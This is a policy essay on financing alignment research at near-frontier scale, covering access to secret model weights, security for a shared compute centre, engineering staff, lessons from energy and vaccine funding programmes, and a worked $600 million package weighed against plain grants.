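Shared computers don't give alignment researchers access to the models they most need to study. The strongest models belong to a few companies, which keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. Researchers can send questions to these models over the internet, but they need the weights or the company's help for most experiments on how a model was trained or how it works inside. This is a particular problem for Britain, which is home to no major AI developer, according to *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), a report in The News International.

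Models with public weights are a partial answer. Anyone with enough chips can retrain them, plant faults in them or study their internals, and publish everything. A shared centre makes this work possible for researchers who lack the chips. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, argue that an openly licensed model can stay out of reach for people who lack computing power, data and expertise, and they recommend a public strategy for access to computing. But results from an open model may not hold for a stronger private one.

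Researchers could also train a strong model of their own. That would give them full control and a record of every stage of training, but it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and create another powerful model that somebody has to guard.

A company could lend its model weights to a shared computing centre or let outside researchers work in its own. Letting them work in its own centre is easier to arrange, and OpenAI has started doing this with selected evaluators, but the company controls the machines and can end the arrangement. Lending weights to an independent centre would give researchers more freedom, though few companies would agree unless the centre was at least as secure as their own.

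### Security good enough to hold them

University computing centres are built to be open. Hundreds of people log in from many places, install their own software and copy data in and out. But a centre that held a leading company's model weights would need a separate group of machines, vetted staff and very few connections to the outside.

RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching that level would take years of further research and help from governments, so even the companies are a long way from it.

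A limit on outgoing data is one of the simpler protections. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the centre lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy the model, or 250 if the thief could compress it to a quarter of its size. Charts and test scores fit easily within the limit, but research on a model's inner workings can produce far more data, so scientists would have to analyse it inside the centre.

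*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's needs. This technique uses special hardware to shield a model's weights while the chips are using them, even from the people who operate the machine. That could make a company more willing to send its model to a public centre. But alignment researchers often need to examine exactly what the hardware is meant to hide. The company and the centre would have to agree on which measurements may leave the protected area, and an outside researcher could still be denied the most interesting ones.

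### Public money for security

Gekker and colleagues also propose that governments and AI companies invest together in security that no company can justify on commercial grounds. They drew on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, and participants ranked such partnerships sixth in importance. The argument resembles the one for alignment research. Suppose a security upgrade costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a model being stolen by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion. The upgrade would reduce expected losses by $600 million in total, but only $100 million of that would go to the company, which is less than the upgrade costs.

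| | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| To the company | $100 million |
| To everyone else | $500 million |
| Total | $600 million |

The upgrade is worth twice its cost, but the company will pay at most $100 million, so a government would have to add $200 million. The government can't easily tell how much the company would have spent without the subsidy, so it risks paying for security the company would have bought anyway.

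Three of the people behind the proposal work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that partnerships of this kind could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. Irregular's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the gap between private and public losses from a theft is plausible even without a survey.

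A government could use security spending to obtain access for alignment researchers. In return for the $200 million, it might require the company to keep a secure area where approved outsiders can retrain a recent model and publish what they find. The company would get better protection and keep its weights in its own facilities. Donors could then pay for the alignment experiments without having to build a secure facility themselves.

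### People to run the machines

A shared cluster also needs engineers to keep thousands of chips working together. A single failed part can stop a long training run, and the researchers who design a safety test often don't know how to restart it. A team of 30 engineers at $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, would cost $12 million a year. That is almost half of what the example cluster earns after its other costs. If the team had to be paid from those earnings, the cluster could support only about $62 million of debt.

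Donated computing makes this shortage easier to overlook, because its advertised value doesn't include salaries. A British team that wins $2 million of NVIDIA's chip time still needs a grant from somebody else to hire people who can use it. The centre could share one group of engineers among many projects, which would cost less than each team hiring its own and would give small teams help they couldn't otherwise afford.

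## How the cases compare, and a funding package worked through

A large alignment programme needs chips, security, staff and independent checks, and these may need different funders. The table compares the main ways funders have paid for energy plants, vaccines and alignment research. Set-up time runs from the law or public launch to the first award, loan or purchase, except for Resolution, where it runs from the first conversation.

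| Case | Who bears the loss | What triggers payment | Can the funder measure the output? | Revenue or collateral | Set-up time | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE demonstration grants | Government and company | Costs in each approved phase | Yes | Sales, once built | About 2 years | New administration cancelled many |
| NER 300 | Mostly the company | Clean energy produced or carbon stored | Yes | Sales, once built | Over 3 years | Permit prices fell, and a new fund replaced it |
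| DOE loans | Owners, then taxpayers | Signed loan, then instalments | Yes | Both | 4 years | Still lending, mostly to established firms |
| Catalyst | Donors first, or shared with investors | Conditions in each deal | Yes | Sales, once built | About 1 year | Stopped new investments |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Manufacturers | Doses supplied | Yes | Sales | 3 years | Completed |
| Frontier Climate's offtakes | Supplier and its investors | Tonnes delivered | Mostly | The contract itself | About 1 year | Still buying |
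| ARPA-E | Mostly government | Costs, with quarterly reviews | Partly, by milestones | None needed | 2 years | Still running on a smaller budget |
| OpenAI's 20 percent | OpenAI | Nothing stated | Not as worded | None | None | Team closed after 10 months |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, donors | Expert selection | With difficulty | None | Under 1 year | No second round planned for 2026 |
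| Grant to Resolution | Coefficient Giving | Hiring and computing needs, for the last third | With difficulty | None | 6 weeks | Just begun |
| Empire AI | State, universities, donors | Purchase of machines | Yes, in computing hours | Chips | Under 1 year | Still running |

### What lasted

Funding tended to last where a contract limited the payer's ability to withdraw. Frontier Climate's buyers can cancel for only a few listed reasons, and they are still buying. OpenAI's pledge had no contract, and the team that was supposed to benefit lasted ten months.

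DOE's cancelled grants are a counterexample, because the companies had signed contracts. *Trump’s ‘vindictive’ use of energy, other grants sparks backlash* (Walton, 2026) reports that DOE told a court that the administration had cancelled grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient’s state". But the contracts let DOE withdraw after any phase, so they did little to bind it.

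A conditional promise is weaker still. In January 2025 DOE made a conditional commitment to guarantee a loan to the Amanecer Puerto Rico project. *DOE cuts solar from loan meant to stop blackouts in Puerto Rico* (Patteson, 2026) describes a very similar loan, with the solar power removed, that the department announced in August 2026. ARPA-E is an exception in the other direction, since it depends on a new vote in Congress every year and has still survived several attempts to close it.

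Funders also need the power to stop weak projects, but they have used it less than their rules suggest. DOE cut off Abound Solar and Fisker before they drew their full loans, but it kept paying for carbon-capture plants that had missed milestones, and ARPA-E ended only about 6 percent of its projects early. The same power let a new administration cancel projects that may have been sound. A contract could guard against both problems by naming the test a project must pass and giving the decision to someone who neither pays for the project nor works on it.

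No single failed project ended any of these programmes. Fourteen years after Solyndra went bankrupt, DOE closed a loan to restart a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to its *Learn more about Loans*. Solyndra still did lasting damage if supporters of the programme are right that the criticism made its staff too cautious. Catalyst and the demonstration grants stopped or shrank when the people in charge of the money changed their minds, which is harder to insure against than a bad project.

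This comparison covers only eleven well-known cases and omits programmes that collapsed before paying anyone. The cases suggest what to put in a contract, but they can't show which feature kept a programme running.

### What changes when the product is knowledge

Velasco and colleagues cite infrastructure research that found projects consistently fail when their financing doesn't suit their stage. Under their scheme, a $250 million alignment experiment belongs with basic research, which depends on public grants, because it has no revenue, even though its size suggests a late-stage project. It would stay in that category even if it succeeded.

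The other differences affect the terms of a contract more than the choice of instrument. Success is hard to verify, so payment should depend on complete data rather than a good result. Findings may have capability spillovers, so the funder must decide before the work starts who can withhold technical details and for how long.

A bad result would embarrass the same companies that own the strongest models. Energy companies kept secrets too, but Southern Company couldn't hide that its Kemper plant was running on natural gas. An AI company could keep quiet about an experiment in which its safety training failed, and outsiders might never learn that it took place.

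### Less time than energy programmes had

Government energy programmes took two to four years to make their first award, and then the plants had to be built. According to Resolution, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive "potentially in the next few years". A funder who agrees needs to set up a programme faster, because two to four years could be most of the time left.

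Suppose a research project takes two years once the money arrives, and its result is useless if very powerful AI comes first. The table shows the chance that the project finishes in time, under three assumptions about how likely such AI is to arrive in any given year.

| Set-up time | 5% a year (about 20 years away on average) | 15% a year (about 7 years) | 30% a year (about 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
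| 6 weeks | 90% | 71% | 47% |
| 1 year | 86% | 61% | 34% |
| 4 years | 74% | 38% | 12% |

Someone with the 5 percent view might accept a four-year wait for a much better programme. At 30 percent, the project loses about three quarters of its value over the same wait, and better terms could hardly make up for that. The calculation undervalues late results, since some alignment research would still be useful after very powerful AI arrived. But it shows why two funders who agree about the research can disagree about how to pay for it.

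New instruments can start quickly when the money is private, because a private donor needs no law or budget vote. Frontier Climate made its first small prepurchases within months of its launch. But an instrument that needs a new government programme is a poor choice for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon.

### A $600 million programme

Suppose a nonprofit wants to spend four years testing safety methods at near-frontier scale. It needs $250 million for hardware, $100 million for security, $150 million for staff and running costs, and $100 million for independent replication.

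At the prices in the earlier cluster example, a $250 million machine provides computing worth $100 million a year. If researchers get 60 percent of it, they have $240 million worth over four years. That would pay for two pairs of training runs at $50 million a run, with a safety method used in one run of each pair, plus $40 million of smaller tests. These runs are about as near to the frontier as the budget can get, though the most expensive training runs cost several times more.

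| Part | Instrument | Who signs | What could fail | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, $250 million | $170 million grant and $80 million loan | Donors, a lender, and a donor who backs the rent | Revenue | Backing donor pays up to $131 million |
| Security, $100 million | $80 million grant paid at milestones, and $20 million from companies | A government and at least one AI company | Company cooperation | Grants pay for $30 million of basic security, and researchers study open models |
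| Staff and running costs, $150 million | Grant, paid in advance into a separate account | At least five funders | A funder withdraws before paying | Programme starts smaller |
| Replication, $100 million | Advance commitment | Donors, a government and an independent judge | Verification | Ordinary research grants |

**Hardware** is the only part that can support a loan. Customers rent 40 percent of the machine for $40 million a year, and $7.5 million of that pays for their share of electricity and upkeep. The other $32.5 million can go towards the loan. A lender that charges 10 percent over four years and wants income of 1.3 times the payments will lend

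($32.5 million ÷ 1.3) × 3.17 ≈ $79 million

where 3.17 is today's value of $1 a year for four years. A loan of $80 million, close to that limit, leaves $170 million for donors.

The formula gives the chips no resale value, which is cautious but reasonable. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors think the chips and the infrastructure around them are worth less than NVIDIA does. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI. If xAI defaults, its lenders can take over a cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it out until they have their money back. McNulty questions whether they would want to, because about 9 percent of such chips fail each year and a cluster's value depends partly on whether the people who know its quirks are still there. A lender to the alignment programme would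 therefore want the staff grant signed before it lent anything.

Rent is also a weak basis for a loan. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that lenders now ask whether a borrower can repay from a source that doesn't depend on the price of computing. By one index, H100 rents fell about 57 percent in the two years to October 2025. Another fall that large would leave the programme with $9.7 million a year to meet loan payments of $25.2 million.

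To pass Feeley's test, the programme needs a donor who promises to cover any shortfall. In the worst case, with no customers, that donor would owe $101 million in loan payments over four years and another $30 million to run the unrented chips, which the researchers could then use.

A chipmaker might offer a guarantee instead. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) describes NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only NVIDIA equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, so a similar one would do little to help a nonprofit attract its first lender. A similar exclusivity condition could also stop the nonprofit from buying cheaper chips from other suppliers.

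**Security** spending should wait until an AI company has agreed in writing to lend a model. If the nonprofit builds a vault first and every company then refuses, the $100 million of security will have no models to protect. The government would pay its $80 million in stages, making the last payment only after outside experts had tried to break in. If a company preferred to keep its model on its own premises, the same money could pay for the access-for-security deal described earlier. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a forum post from November 2025, likewise suggests subsidising very good physical security at AI companies' data centres.

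If no company signs, the programme still has to protect the models it trains itself, which costs perhaps $30 million. It spends $70 million less, but researchers cannot test whether their methods work on the strongest models.

**Staff and running costs** have to be covered by a grant because the money won't be repaid. About $45 million covers electricity and upkeep for the researchers' share of the machine, and the other $105 million pays for about 65 people at $400,000 each a year. The donors pay in advance and keep the money out of AI shares. Velasco and colleagues suggest releasing an initial sum, usually for 12 months, and paying the rest according to progress. In this package, that rule should apply to the experiments but not to salaries.

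Velasco and colleagues also recommend that no funder hold more than 20 percent of the votes, so the programme would need at least five funders. UK AISI has already brought governments, companies and donors into one fund for alignment research, though at £27 million that fund was about a seventeenth of the size of this programme. An AI company could contribute money or lend a model, but it should have no vote on what the researchers publish.

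**Replication** suits an advance commitment because a contract can specify exactly what the second team must deliver. A $100 million commitment could provide $50 million to repeat one large training run, $40 million for twenty smaller experiments at $2 million each, and $10 million for further tests of the finished models. Teams get 30 percent at the start, since few universities could wait for the whole sum, and 70 percent when an independent judge confirms that their data are complete. The judge doesn't decide whether the safety method worked. If experts can't agree on what counts as a faithful replication, the judge has nothing to check, and the $100 million becomes a set of ordinary grants.

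If revenue, verification and company cooperation all failed at once, the programme would need about $581 million in grants instead of the planned $500 million. Donors and governments could probably cover the difference. The greater harm would be to the research, because researchers would have no access to the strongest models and no agreed way to confirm their results.

### The case for plain grants

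Even if everything goes to plan, five sixths of the money is grants or close to it. The lender supplies $80 million of the rest and the AI companies $20 million, but donors save less than that $100 million. Without a loan, donors could buy a machine three fifths the size for $150 million and let researchers use all of it. After counting rent, interest and resale, buying the larger machine with a loan saves donors only about $13 million in today's money. Adding the companies' $20 million brings the saving from the new instruments to $33 million, or 5.5 percent of the programme's cost.

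A short delay would cancel that out, and the legal work on the loan alone could take four months. For someone who expects a 15 percent chance of very powerful AI each year, a programme that starts four months late loses about 5.5 percent of its value. The same loss takes two months at 30 percent and about 13 months at 5 percent.

Grants can move much faster than that, and Resolution's took six weeks. Speed can decide whether a project happens. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalls giving start-up money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower grant would probably have come too late. Grants can also come from several funders, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI raised its money from a group including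 Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

Donors are also less short of money than before. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press article published by KQED. If grantmakers are already too busy to spend what they have, saving them $33 million achieves little. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have given away will usually "just sit in an account for another year".

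Some researchers might not want the hardware either. According to *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, safety researchers outside the AI companies don't feel very short of computing power, while those inside say they get a lot of value from having plenty. The post includes a guess that safety research could absorb about $100 million of compute a year. This is probably too low now, because the post treats AI agents that automate safety research as a future possibility, and Anthropic has since put such agents to work. The post also suggests that outsiders probably haven't imagined what they could do with far more compute. Still, a funder should see a list of experiments that need a $250 million machine before buying one.

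### What the contracts are for

These objections are mostly right about the loan but weaker against the other contracts, whose main purpose isn't to save money. Even a fast grant can't get a nonprofit access to a secret model, because its owner will want written terms on security and publication. The commitment to pay for replication protects money that a research team would otherwise be tempted to spend on its own experiments when costs rose. The advance payment protects salaries from a fall in AI shares, which a fast grant paid in yearly instalments does not.

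The fast grants have also been smaller and paid for different work. FAR.AI's commitments come to about 5 percent of the $600 million, and Resolution plans no large training runs. A donor might be able to approve $600 million in six weeks, but nobody has yet done so for alignment research. That sum would be more than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Several funders would probably have to share the cost, and they would need to negotiate with each other even if they all gave plain grants.

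The research team could start work while others negotiate access with the AI companies, since only the largest experiments would have to wait for the contracts. Donors could give $40 million immediately, about $26 million for the first year's staff and $14 million for rented computing. The team would start with small experiments, which it needs in any case to decide which methods deserve a $50 million run. If a company signed within the year, the funders would buy the hardware and build the security. If none did, the team would continue with open models and a smaller budget.

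This plan still takes grantmakers' time. Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Two people spending six months on contracts could therefore delay $30 million to $100 million of other grants. That delay may be worth accepting for access to the strongest models, but it is far too large for a loan that saves $13 million.
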